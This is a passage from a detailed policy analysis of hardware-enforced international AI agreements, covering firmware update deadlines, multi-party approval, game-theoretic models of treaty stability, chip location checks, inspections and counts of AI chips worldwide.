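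*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* leaves approval by several parties to future work, and Ansari knows of no detailed design for sharing the authority to disable chips. Ansari also expects countries that import chips to resist remote control by the countries that make them. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model for an AI inspectorate, works with the consent of its member states and can't shut down a nuclear plant remotely.

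### Stopping secret extensions

Attestation would catch some secret extensions, but not those on chips that a state has hidden and reported lost. A hidden chip still running version 8 would lock when that version expired, but repeated extensions could keep it running under the old rules for years.

Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's private key inside a tamper-resistant signing device to prevent double approval. The device would put a serial number or a time on everything it signed and keep a record. If an approver had already signed version 9, the device would not sign an extension of version 8 that overlapped with it. They leave the details to further research.

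Such a device would be a tempting target because a state could free a large number of chips by breaking into it, instead of physically tampering with each chip. The state keeps the device on its own territory and can study it for as long as it likes. Once it had the key, it could sign extensions without leaving any record.

Backup copies of the key are another difficulty. Approvers would want several, because losing the only copy would block every future update. But if the copies didn't share one record, an approver could sign version 9 with one device and the extension with another. Petrie and Aarne point out that it is easy to prove someone has signed an update by showing the signature. Proving that someone has not signed one would probably take evidence from every device that holds the key.

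Another option is to do without extensions and accept that any approver can halt AI development. Aarne and Petrie think this could be justified, since the consequences of advanced AI would affect everyone. They also discuss giving each bloc the power to disable much of the others' computing. They don't expect blocs to use this power regularly, but it would give countries that had fallen behind a way to make the leaders slow down or share their technology.

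A veto would do less damage if it applied only to chips used for AI research and development. In a deadlock, those chips would stop, while chips that run finished models would switch to a fallback rulebook that allowed ordinary use. Existing services could continue, including those that essential systems depend on, but nobody could build a more powerful model.

This depends on being able to separate research from ordinary use. Ansari warns that the boundary between training models and running them may become less reliable, partly because developers can get better results from a finished model by giving it more computing power when it runs. Aarne and Petrie themselves observe that a state could run AI research assistants to find more efficient ways to train models. The chips would only be running finished models, so a deadlock might slow research without stopping it.

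### Protecting users from the approvers

Requiring many signatures protects the approvers from one another, but it does little for a company, a university or a small country if all the approvers agree on a harmful rule, such as one that makes chips report on their users. Aarne and Petrie recommend that states commit to using the system only against genuine threats to international security, and write protections into national laws or even constitutions. They would also exempt personal devices from enforcement. But these protections last only as long as governments respect them, so the flexHEG reports also consider limits built into the chips.

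A fallback rulebook would be the most direct of these. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights, because it would always allow some kinds of computing, whatever the approvers later decided. It could allow any computation on a small enough group of chips. Each chip would have to confirm how many others it was connected to, and that the group's outside connection was too slow for the group to join a larger cluster. The size limit could match the number of chips that criminals or terrorists could obtain anyway, since a lower limit would burden honest users without stopping malicious ones.

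The fallback could also allow specific programs at any scale. Authorities might sign a particular model, together with its safeguards, as safe to run. If they did this for most popular models, many chips could work under the fallback all the time, and their owners would need an operating licence only for development. However, approval would be irrevocable, and people may discover how dangerous a model is only long after its release. A state that could approve its own programs could also do so to get around the rulebook.

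Petrie and Aarne mention a simpler version that lets a chip run anything, but at reduced performance. The performance level would be hard to choose, because setting it too high would let owners ignore the rulebook and still do most of what they want, while setting it too low would make the guarantee almost worthless.

A generous fallback would make deadlock less frightening and might remove the need for extensions. States might also accept majority voting more readily, because an outvoted state could let its firmware expire and use the fallback. Aarne and Petrie doubt that this would satisfy the major powers, which still could not do advanced AI research while they held out.

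A permanent guarantee also makes any mistakes in it permanent. Suppose the fallback has a bug that lets chips misreport how many others they are connected to. The approvers can publish a corrected version, but they can't force owners to install it. An owner who wants to exploit the bug can let the current firmware expire, and the chip will switch to the flawed fallback automatically.

Even without bugs, a fixed exemption would become more generous over time. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, past trends suggest that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls to a third each year. The draft treaty exempts groups of chips with no more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips. If the trend continued for three years, 16 H100s could train an equally capable model in the same time as 432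 could before. A treaty body could lower its threshold in response, but nobody could lower a threshold built into a permanent fallback.

The speed limit on outside connections would have the same problem. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on computers spread across continents and linked at ordinary internet speeds. One project exchanged results between sites only once every 38 minutes. A limit that keeps small groups of chips separate today might not in a few years.

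Aarne and Petrie think a fallback would be too hard to build into early flexHEGs but might be possible to add later. Under unanimity, adding it would require every approver to agree to give up some of its own power.

### Limits on future rules

Another way to protect users is to restrict what later versions of the rulebook can contain. Some restrictions would be easy to code, such as having a chip reject any update that set the compute limit below 10²⁴ FLOP. But Aarne and Petrie see no precise way to write the protection that states would want most, a ban on future rules that favour or harm a particular country. Petrie and Aarne add that a firm commitment to any restriction would require code that no update could change. If a later danger made a forbidden kind of rule necessary, the approvers could not introduce it on chips already in use.

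A rule that later versions may only loosen the restrictions is easier to apply. The approvers would not have to write it into the code, because making updates voluntary has much the same effect: owners can ignore any version that restricts them further. Owners would then not have to worry that a future update will bring in surveillance or demands they can't meet. But the approvers could not force security fixes on owners, respond to new dangers with stricter rules or add new kinds of enforcement, such as licences.

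Such a system would have to start out strict. Aarne and Petrie imagine a serious AI incident that convinces governments the danger is real but leaves them unsure how great it is. Chips would then block all computing above a moderate limit except uses the approvers had found safe, and later versions would allow more uses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also distinguishes firmware that lists what is allowed from firmware that lists what is forbidden, and expects the choice to affect how feasible the restrictions are. A list of permitted uses is safer when the approvers don't yet know what to forbid, but it blocks every harmless program that nobody has reviewed.

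Almost none of the world's chips would have these restrictions at first. Aarne and Petrie suggest starting with data centres that run a few approved models. Research would move to the new chips later, after a pause in advanced AI development prompted by the incident. Even if the chips never expired, they could give owners a reason to update. Chips used for research could be designed to send advanced models only to chips that could attest to running a recent version, so owners who wanted the best models would have to update. Owners who already had a model and only wanted to train it further would not have this reason to update. And since the starting limit could never fall, more efficient training methods would eventually allow dangerous models to be built below it.

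Petrie and colleagues also describe an arrangement that needs no approvers. A state could lock its own chips into a set of rules for a fixed period, and the chips could prove to other states that it had done so. Its rivals could make matching commitments. Each state would promise to renew its commitment some time before it expired, so the others would have warning if it did not. No state could impose a rule on another or shut down another's chips by refusing to sign. But nothing would force a state to renew, so it could leave by letting its commitment expire.

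## Game theory: whether states would keep to such an agreement

Expiry dates and joint signatures bind a state only until it finds a way round them. After that, its choice depends on whether breaking the agreement looks better than keeping it. Since 2024, several researchers have modelled this choice using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their models usually have two players, representing the United States and China.

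### When breaking the agreement pays

Aarne and Petrie start with two equal rivals that have already joined an agreement. As long as both keep to it, the balance of power stays roughly as it is and they avoid the main risks, an outcome worth 1 to each. If one state secretly breaks the agreement, the other eventually finds out and abandons it too, and they race to develop the most powerful AI.

With probability p, the race ends in a catastrophe for both, such as a great-power war or the loss of control over an AI system. That is worth 0. If there is no catastrophe, the state that broke the agreement first wins with probability q. Winning is worth U and losing is worth 0, so the state can expect U(1 − p)q from breaking the agreement. The agreement is stable as long as

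U(1 − p)q < 1

If the other state responded immediately, q would be close to 0.5. The longer the first state can race alone, the higher q gets.

| Value of winning (U) | Chance of catastrophe (p) | Agreement is stable while q is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

Aarne and Petrie use U = 1.5 and p = 0.1 as their main example. Breaking the agreement would then make sense only if a state had odds of about three to one in its favour, and they think fast detection could make such odds very unlikely. With U = 2, a slight advantage is enough to justify breaking it, and with U = 4 the agreement fails even if the other side responds immediately.

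Some evidence supports the value of p. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie use a higher figure because their p is the risk without international coordination and includes lesser catastrophes. The value of U is mostly a judgement, though the model is very sensitive to it. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount might have a U between 2 and 10, while one that was content with its present position would have a U near 1.

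If p is high enough, the agreement is stable no matter how large the advantage of moving first is. Aarne and Petrie mistakenly give this threshold as p > 1/U. Setting q = 1 in their condition gives U(1 − p) < 1, so the correct threshold is p > 1 − 1/U. The two thresholds are equal only at U = 2. At U = 4, the printed threshold is 0.25 and the correct one is 0.75, so the error makes agreements look much safer than they are when U is large. The other figures in their example are correct.

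*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a similar model in which a state that builds alone is sure to win. In that model, a mutual pause becomes stable at p = 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. In Aarne and Petrie's units, a state gains U − 1 from winning and loses 1 from catastrophe, so the post's formula gives the corrected threshold, 1 − 1/U.

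Even the corrected threshold is somewhat optimistic. A state certain to win could slow down and take more care, which would lower p until breaking the agreement became worthwhile again. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge this.

They also apply the model to a state that is already ahead, and think that even one with an 80% chance of winning might join for plausible values of U and p. In their main example it narrowly would not, because racing would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, compared with 1 for cooperating. It would join only if the other state offered concessions worth about 8% of the value of cooperation, or if p were above about 0.17.

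### Verification compared with enforcement

The model also helps to compare agreements that only verify compliance with those in which the chips enforce a rulebook. Under verification alone, a state that detects a violation can abandon the limits at once, which keeps q near 0.5. But both sides have many unrestricted chips that they can immediately switch to forbidden work, so the agreement could collapse into a very fast and dangerous race.

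An enforced rulebook prevents this kind of sudden exit. But a firmware flaw that let one state secretly remove the restrictions on its chips would raise q, because the rival might need a long time to remove the restrictions on its own chips. The first state's lead would grow more slowly if it had to unlock its chips one by one.

Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification would probably be more stable than enforcement, provided that the verified rules address the risks. The prospect of a sudden race even helps, because a higher chance of catastrophe (p) makes breaking the agreement less attractive. Suppose, for illustration, that U = 2, and that verification gives q = 0.55 and p = 0.2, while enforcement gives q = 0.8 and p = 0.1. Breaking the agreement would then be worth 0.88 under verification and 1.44 under enforcement. These figures measure only the temptation to break the agreement,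 but if a false alarm ended either agreement, the race that followed would be twice as likely to end in catastrophe under verification as under enforcement.

If most attempts to free chips would fail, as supporters of enforcement might argue, violations would be rarer, but states may still be tempted to try. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability s, and a failed attempt goes unnoticed and leaves the state no worse off. Trying is then worth s × U(1 − p)q + (1 − s), which is more than 1 whenever U(1 − p)q is more than 1, for any s above zero. To deter attempts, the hardware also has to make them expensive or easy to detect.

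Aarne and Petrie make an exception for the case where a state could do catastrophic damage or gain a decisive advantage by breaking the rules for only a few hours. Its rivals would then have no time to respond, and enforcement would be more stable. In April 2025, they did not find this case particularly plausible.

### What late updates do to the odds

The model does not include firmware updates, so their effect on stability must be inferred from it. If a state delays installing a stricter version while its rival installs it, the delaying state gains a lead, which raises its q.

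Suppose that q starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.05 for each month of delay. With U = 1.5 and p = 0.1, the agreement would stay stable for almost five months. With U = 2, it would stay stable for just over one month, so a 90-day update lifetime would be too long and a 30-day one would be barely short enough. Nobody has measured what a month's head start is worth, but the example shows why update lifetimes should be shorter when the stakes are higher.

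If every state were equally slow to update, none would gain an advantage just by staying on the old rules. But flaws would stay unpatched for longer, so a state that found one would have more time to exploit it. In the model, updates therefore work best when they are both quick and simultaneous.

A late update is also hard to interpret, because it could be a technical failure or the start of a breakout. The other state may start a race by mistake if it abandons the agreement, or fall behind if it waits. Aarne and Petrie treat breaking the agreement as yes-or-no, but they point out that real behaviour ranges from refusing an inspection to training a forbidden model in a secret data centre. They think that an agreement could recover from a small violation, perhaps with more intrusive inspections for a while, but that trust would be difficult to rebuild.

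Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, estimates the effect of a slow response. In his model, a leader and a follower six months behind agree to pause AI development for 36 months, but both keep adding computing power. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly resumed work on the first day, but only 5.7 months if it resumed after two years, even though the visible gap between the two would not have changed.

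The leader has to discover the breakout and restart its own programme within that time. As the time shrinks, deterrence requires more monitoring, and neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from cooperating. With Gan's illustrative values, the agreement can last until month 18.9. It can last only until month 14.8 if restarting takes one month, and until month 10.9 if restarting takes two. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting.

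If another state broke the rules, the leader would have to lift the restrictions on its own chips before it could restart the restricted AI work. That could take months if it required a new firmware version, and the state that broke the rules might refuse to sign one. States could prepare emergency firmware in advance, but this would also give each of them an easy way out of the agreement.

### If losing is better than catastrophe

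Aarne and Petrie give defeat and catastrophe the same value, 0, and admit that this is unrealistic, since a state would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. Correcting this could lower or raise the limit on q. In their main example, the limit falls from 0.74 to 0.61 if defeat is worth 0.5, because a state loses less if its gamble fails. It rises to 0.81 if defeat stays at 0 and catastrophe is worth −1.

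*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. The first to build it gets a payoff A, and the other gets a positive payoff B. If either country rushes, both lose c. A country that doesn't rush while its rival does has a probability x of being first, so rushing alone raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting c.

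If A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.3, that gain is 1.2. When c is below 1.2, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by rushing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual rush. When c is above 1.2, mutual restraint is stable, so a high risk makes an agreement possible. It does not guarantee one, because a mutual rush is also stable, since a country that expects its rival to rush will still rush itself.

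Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is of this second kind, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. (Their table swaps the last two figures, apparently by mistake.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine. They conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

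This depends on mutual restraint being worth so much more than the alternatives. If it were worth 3 instead of 10, a state would need to be more than 50% sure that its rival would also show restraint.

The value of winning is also disputed. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains five papers that disagree about the dangers of a race. In one of them, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a state destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons or block every missile, so the winner still could not safely invade. If leaders believed this, U might be close to 1, and at U = 1.1 even a 10% risk of catastrophe would make the agreement stable for every q.

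### Unequal rivals

In Aarne and Petrie's model, the leading state has the most to gain from racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that the trailing state is more likely to break a pause. The findings differ because Aarne and Petrie assume that cooperation preserves the present balance of power, whereas Roussel and colleagues assume that development continues more safely after the pause and that the leader will probably still win.

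They put the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%. If the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas imply that two evenly matched states can sustain a pause once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If one state has an 88% chance of winning, the other will keep to the pause only if catastrophe is at least about 3.6 times as bad. A rulebook that promised the lagging state a share of the benefits would reduce its reason to cheat.

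In Gan's model, an agreement is harder when rivals have equal computing power, because they have less time to respond. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, and no agreement could start at the model's standard monitoring cost. Roussel and colleagues model a single decision, so they don't capture this reduction in response time.

### Whether the other side would retaliate

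All of this assumes that a state would respond to a violation by racing. In Aarne and Petrie's model, a state has nothing to lose by racing because defeat is as bad as catastrophe. Gan lets a state prefer second place to a race that might destroy everyone. In his scenario where a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would rather stay paused than race after a violation, so its threat to race does not deter anyone. After six months of safety research the threat becomes believable, but the agreement then lasts only until month 10.4. A very high chance of catastrophe, which guarantees stability in Aarne and Petrie's model, can therefore undermine stability in Gan's.

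Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes instead that the prospect of a worse catastrophe does not slow a race that is already under way. If a rival is going to deploy AGI anyway, and a catastrophe would hit both sides equally, a state faces the same danger whether it deploys or waits. Its choice then depends only on the fear of coming second. This holds fully only if a second racer adds no risk of its own.

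Tan's result is compatible with the others, because Aarne and Petrie start from an agreement already in force, and Abraham and colleagues start from a choice made before the race. Fear of catastrophe might keep states in an agreement but not stop them from racing after it collapses. This strengthens the case for avoiding sudden collapse, which is the main weakness of verification.

States could also respond with sabotage. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that both sides sabotage each other in a single-round game, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Repeated rounds make the rivalry worse in his model, but cooperation may become possible once the model includes risks that build up over time. Abraham and colleagues find that repeated rounds can help if careful development brings large benefits in the meantime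 and AGI is unlikely to arrive soon.

The outcome in all these models depends on what leaders believe, a point Karl Mueller makes about deterrence in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about p. With U = 2, a government that put the risk at 30% would keep to the agreement while its q was below 0.71, but one that put the risk at 5% would break it once its q reached 0.53. The deadlines for updates would have to be short enough to keep the less worried government in the agreement.

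## Treaty studies: how inspectors could tell that chips are up to date

A deadline for updates deters cheating only if other states can find out who has missed it. Suppose version 9 of the firmware contains a lower compute limit, and every chip covered by the agreement must run it by 1 April. On 2 April, an international inspectorate wants to know whether a chip in a Malaysian data centre complies. The chip can send a signed report that it runs version 9. Whether the inspectorate should believe the report depends on who made the chip, where it has been since, and whether anyone has opened it.

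### Production and sampling

Monitoring would have to start in the factory, because a chip with a built-in back door could report any firmware version its owner chose. Aarne and Petrie propose that an international body, the member states or both should supervise the production of guarantee processors. Engineers could lock the factory's machines to the agreed design, so that making anything else would need approval from the body's representative. Each major bloc might keep one person on site, and someone other than the manufacturer would test every processor. Each production line's processors would go to randomly chosen testing facilities, so a state that had corrupted one facility couldn't send its faulty processors there.

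Testers would then examine a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000, much more thoroughly. They would feed each device unexpected inputs, tamper with it to see whether it disables itself, and image its circuits to compare them with the agreed design.

If inspectors sample a share r of all devices, each compromised device has a chance of 1 − r of escaping. All N compromised devices escape with probability (1 − r)ᴺ, so the chance of catching at least one is

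1 − (1 − r)ᴺ

Aarne and Petrie use this formula but mislabel it as the chance that no compromised device is sampled. Their result for 1,000 compromised devices, 63%, is the correct chance of catching the batch.

| Compromised devices | Caught if inspectors sample 1 in 1,000 | Caught if inspectors sample 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 95% | over 99.9% |

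Sampling works best against large training runs. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 3,000 compromised chips would need about four months to exceed a limit of 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and 100 chips would need almost ten years. A state that wanted to break the limit quickly would have to compromise so many devices that the sample would probably include one. Sampling does very little to stop a thief who needs only one compromised device to copy a finished model.

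The percentages assume that the examination always finds the flaw. If it finds only half of all flaws, the chance of catching 1,000 devices at the lower sampling rate falls from 63% to 39%. Aarne and Petrie suggest saving money by imaging only some of the sampled devices. If testers imaged one in ten of them, and only imaging could reveal the back door, the chance would fall from 63% to 9.5%.

### Delivery and the register

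After testing, an international register would record the chip's identity, its owner and preferably its location. The chip would travel in packaging that shows whether anyone has opened it. Aarne and Petrie also want each customer to receive a random selection of devices, so that a state that had corrupted a whole batch couldn't buy that batch.

For updates, the register is mainly useful for showing the inspectorate how many reports to expect. If a data centre sends 9,900 valid reports of version 9 but the register lists 10,000 chips there, the inspectorate can ask the owner about the other 100. The owner might answer that those chips have broken down, which is why Aarne and Petrie want owners to send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction.

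Delivery is a weak point, because a chip in a crate has no power and can't report anything. The packaging would reveal a break-in only once the crate arrived, and if the crate never arrived, the inspectorate would have only the chip's entry in the register.

Aarne and Petrie think an agreement could eventually do without a register, but only if the devices were perfectly tamper-proof, always blocked violations and faced no competition from chips without the enforcement hardware. They consider this very unlikely when states first rely on the devices. A register also can't help with unregistered chips, such as those in a secret data centre.

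### Proof of the firmware version

To check the Malaysian chip remotely, the inspectorate would send it a new random number. The chip would return an attestation containing that number, the chip's identity, its firmware version and its minimum version (the oldest firmware it will still accept). The random number would stop the owner from reusing an attestation from an earlier check.

The minimum version also has to be 9, or the owner could go back to version 8 after the report goes out. One report after the deadline would then be enough until version 10 came out, as long as nobody tampered with the chip.

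Someone who extracted the chip's private key could sign a report of any firmware version. Even a genuine report shows only that the chip runs version 9, which may have a flaw that lets the owner get past the limit.

Operators of military data centres with no outside connection may refuse to let such reports leave the site. Inspectors could instead visit and collect reports on the spot from a random sample of chips. If 3% of the chips at a large site were out of date, a sample of 100 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 0.03% were out of date, the chance would be 3%. Inspectors could therefore confirm with fairly little effort that a site had not ignored an update altogether, but finding a few dozen outdated chips among 100,000 would require checking a large share of them.

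### Checking where a chip is

Inspectors need to know where a chip is before they can examine it. In a delay-based check, also called a ping-based check, a trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip is at most 150 × t kilometres away. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply after two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,750 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds.

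An owner can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but can't make the reply arrive early. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, GPS is a poor alternative because its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through data centre walls.

*Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), an early paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found that chips could probably verify their location soon and fairly cheaply with software alone. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a more cautious study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that the US government could use location checks to enforce its export controls at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". The checks would produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but they have significant shortcomings,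 which CSET thinks have received too little attention.

Jacob Feldgoise, one of the study's authors, explains its comparison of methods in an interview with Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). His team judged five kinds of method by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only ping-based checks and physical inspections passed. The team then simulated more than 10 million different scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings.

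That result is about finding smuggled chips. Inspectors enforcing a rulebook would also have to look for broken enclosures, which pings can't detect, so the result doesn't show that fewer inspectors would be enough. CSET itself recommends using inspections to follow up leads from pings.

The checks are also accurate only to about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET estimate reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A check might not distinguish a data centre in Singapore from one just across the border in Malaysia, and it can't show who is using a chip remotely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies the private key as the main security problem. If someone extracts the key and installs it in a machine in Malaysia, that machine can respond to checks in place of a chip anywhere in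 the world.

*The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, objects that the checks could make AI chips less secure. CSET recommends having the chip's firmware sign the replies, and estimates that a worldwide system would need between 39 and 500 servers. R Street argues that signing in firmware would open a network path into the most protected part of the chip, and that attackers could overload the servers or manipulate the delays. Such attacks would be more serious under a rulebook. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips found away from their registered location could lose their operating licences, so an attack on the servers might shut down chips that had never moved.

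Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, already has a tool called Fleet Intelligence that lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips to US auditors. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool, but it has given no start date. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the tool is free, and according to Voltgrid News it covers more than 100,000 chips. Some US lawmakers want to make location checks compulsory through a bill called the Chip Security Act.

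An international scheme would need servers that rival states trust. For export controls, CSET recommends that a certified third party run the servers and that a single body be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. The United States can appoint such a body by itself for export controls, but under an international scheme it would have to agree on one with China.

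### Visits by inspectors

During a random visit, inspectors would check that the registered owner still had the chip and that nobody had tampered with its enclosure. They could also get a fresh report of the chip's firmware version, with much less doubt about which device had produced it.

Visits are most useful if inspectors can also learn what happened between visits. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each device log when it is switched on and off, since someone who wanted to open it would probably switch it off first. The owner would have to explain any gaps in the log. Tamper-resistant cameras could also watch the racks, as long as the pictures revealed nothing about the work the chips were doing.

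Inspectors can make up for small samples by repeating inspections. If a state has tampered with 100 devices and inspectors examine one in every 1,000 devices each month, they have a 9.5% chance of finding a tampered device in any month and about a 70% chance over a year. These figures assume that tampering leaves damage that stays visible. If a state could open an enclosure and reseal it perfectly, more inspections of the same kind would not detect the tampering.

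Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to look for the people behind such attempts. An agency might notice that a rival's AI researchers had changed their habits, or that a company buying equipment seemed to be a front.

### What the treaty proposals include

Most proposals for international AI agreements combine several of these methods. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, and the table shows how many of them include each measure relevant to monitoring chips.

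| Measure | Proposals that include it |
|---|---|
| Register of chip locations | 7 |
| On-site inspectors | 7 |
| Challenge inspections, made at sites under suspicion | 6 |
| Tracking of chip production | 6 |
| Tamper-proof cameras | 5 |
| Verification by the chip itself | 4 |
| Remote off-switches | 4 |
| Inspection of chip factories | 3 |
| Firmware-based licensing | 3 |
| Moving chips into monitored facilities | 1 |

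None of their categories covers checking whether firmware is up to date. This is understandable, because most of the proposals rely on people or external equipment to find violations, so outdated firmware would not by itself let an owner break the rules unnoticed. Firmware versions become important when the chips themselves have to apply the rules.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025, is the only proposal that would move chips into monitored facilities. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, could operate only in a monitored facility. Inspectors would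 at first have continuous physical access to the chips there.

An outdated chip in such a facility is a manageable problem. If inspectors can't establish what some chips are doing, the operator must switch them off, and inspectors verify that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this enough to control chips in known facilities, because in the worst case the operator can cut the power to the whole building.

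Aarne and Petrie's scheme depends much more on the hardware. Owners could keep registered devices in their own data centres, and inspectors would check only a random sample. This would be far less intrusive, but the inspectorate would have to trust the enclosure, the private key and the firmware of every chip it didn't check.

A 2025 proposal by Harack and colleagues falls between these two. Koopmanschap and Barten's tables show that it includes on-site inspectors, cameras and a register, as well as firmware-based licensing and verification by the chips. It also uses whistleblowers, intelligence and measurements by equipment outside the chips, so it doesn't depend on any single method.

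Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, develop this layered approach in most detail, drawing on 18 interviews with experts. They describe six layers of verification:

- security features built into the chips;
- network taps, which read the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use;
- programmes for whistleblowers;
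- interviews with staff;
- the work of national intelligence agencies.

Only the first layer could report a firmware version directly. The network taps and sensors would show what the chips were doing, so they might reveal a training run above the new limit even if a chip had falsely reported version 9. Some types of taps and sensors could also be added to chips that lack built-in security. Staff would probably know about a missed update too, since somebody has to install it. Baker and colleagues think whistleblowers are well suited to reporting security practices that affect many employees' daily work.

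Several layers of verification help only if they fail for different reasons. If two independent layers each miss 30% of violations, together they miss 9%. But if both rely on the same private key, someone who steals it may defeat both.

Baker and colleagues also distinguish between checking declared computing and looking for undeclared computing. A state that wants to cheat will choose whichever is easier to hide. Suppose inspectors would catch 99% of outdated chips in registered data centres but only 20% of secret data centres. A state that wanted to keep using version 8 would then use a secret data centre, and better checks of registered chips would not make it more likely to be caught.

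### Relying on inspectors or on chips

The best reason to rely on inspectors is that they could start soon. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that most of the technical methods it reviews need years of research, but that physical access can often replace them. With existing technology, inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. Baker and colleagues similarly expect the verification layers that depend on staff to need relatively little preparation. They warn that states could probably get round the chip features, network taps and sensors until research has advanced substantially.

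But governments may not accept foreign inspectors with permanent access to their most valuable data centres. An inspector might learn how a company trains its models or what a military uses them for, and states have long insisted that arms inspections not expose such secrets. Continuous supervision also becomes expensive as the number of sites grows.

Supporters of enforcement through chips reply that it could make inspection less intrusive. If a chip reliably blocks forbidden work, inspectors don't need to know what permitted work it is doing. They can examine the outside of a sealed device and check its firmware version without seeing anyone's code or data. Koopmanschap and Barten think automated checks would lower the cost of monitoring and make governments more willing to join an agreement. The MIRI draft also foresees fewer inspections once chips have suitable tamper-resistant mechanisms.

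Baker and colleagues nevertheless advise caution with verification methods that can also enforce rules. Like the flexHEG designers, they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

The inspectors' side of this argument is stronger for a first agreement, because the reply depends on chips that reliably block forbidden work, and nobody has yet shown that such chips can withstand attacks by a state. States could begin with frequent visits and reduce them as the hardware proved reliable.

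*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls for exercises in which people try to evade a verification system to reveal its weaknesses. Aarne and Petrie propose inviting intelligence agencies to attack the production process and rewarding those that succeed. Successful attacks would show the designers what to repair, but failed attacks would be harder to interpret, because a state that had found a secret way in would have good reason not to reveal it.

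## Stock counts: chips that are outdated, unsupported or missing

An update deadline affects only chips that can install the update and that somebody can find. When version 9 of the firmware is due, four groups of chips could still be running without it.

| Group | Why the chips lack version 9 | How they weaken an agreement | Remedy that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdue chips | Their owners have not installed it | Owners keep the old rules for a while after their rivals have given them up | Firmware or licences that expire |
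| Unsupported chips | Their maker has stopped releasing firmware for them | Flaws stay open, and new rules never arrive | Maintenance by someone else, or a limit on how many can work together |
| Legacy chips | They lack the enforcement hardware | No rule binds them at all | Registration and inspection, then retrofitting or retirement |
| Missing chips | Nobody outside knows where they are or what they run | A state can use them for secret work | Refusal of new licences, and a search |

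Overdue chips are the easiest to deal with, because they stop working when their firmware or licence expires. The other groups can last for years, and they overlap. None of today's AI chips has a guarantee processor, so all of them would be legacy chips at the start of a flexHEG agreement. A chip smuggled last year is therefore both missing and legacy, and refusing it a licence would achieve nothing because it runs without one.

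### How many chips there are

Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. They take the figure from *AI Chip Owners*, a database run by the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the chips to named companies. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

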